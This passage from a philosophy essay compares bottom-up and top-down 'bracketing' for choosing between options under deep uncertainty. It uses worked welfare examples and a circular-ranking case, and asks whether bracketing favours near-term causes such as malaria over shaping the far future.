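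#### Two ways to bracket

This simple method, called bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each individual for whom the better option is unclear and adds up the interests of the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject it because of cases like the following, in which the world could be in either of two states and nobody has any idea how likely each is.

| Option | Welfare of Ann, Bob and Cal in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 |
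|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Option B has the higher total in both states. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, or which is better for Cal, so bottom-up bracketing excludes both of them and recommends A because it is better for Ann. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups whose combined interests clearly favour one option. Here that group is all three people, so top-down bracketing recommends B.

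*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the method they rejected. It argues that if individual people are what matter, one should settle what is best for each of them before adding anything up. Ann has a clear complaint if the donor chooses B, while neither Bob nor Cal has a clear complaint against A, so the method favors A. This takes Ann seriously, but it has a serious drawback, since everyone can see in advance that B will produce nearly twice as much welfare whatever happens.

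Both methods can rank options in a circle. Suppose option A gives Ann 3 and Bob 0, and option C gives Ann 1 and Bob 5. Option B gives Ann 2 and Bob anything from −10 to +20. When we compare B with either of the others, we bracket Bob and count only Ann, so A is better than B and B is better than C. But C is better than A, because both people's outcomes are known and C's total is 6 while A's is 3. Someone with circular preferences might accept a series of trades that left them worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by evaluating whole plans. They first rule out plans that ordinary comparisons of expected value would not allow a person to carry out, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest.

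#### What bracketing does to the overlap argument

Bracketing does not easily save the overlap argument. A supporter could say that a project clearly makes a suffering lock-in less likely, and set aside its other long-run effects as too uncertain. But an opponent could just as well pick out the chance that the project causes a near miss and set aside everything else. DiGiovanni raised this problem about bracketing in general, since there are many ways to divide up an action's effects, and different ones favour different actions.

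Impartial Partially replies that individuals are a natural unit, because nobody chooses them to get a particular answer. This is convincing for malaria nets but less so for lock-in, because the people or digital minds who would suffer in a terrible future might never exist in a better one, so it is hard to compare how each would fare under two options. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. The better option will then usually be unclear for regions far from Earth and far in the future, and bracketing will set those regions aside.

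For this reason, Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with clear near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future. It could still support some work on risks in the overlap. If a fanatic might seize permanent power within the next few decades, people alive today would be among the first victims, and preventing this would be good for them even if nobody could predict its effects over the next billion years. The same is true of stopping an AI that might kill everyone. But under bracketing, these count as dangers to some eight billion people rather than to 10^52 possible lives, so reducing them gets no automatic priority over fighting malaria and other present problems. Bracketing would usually exclude a risk that threatened only digital minds in distant galaxies.
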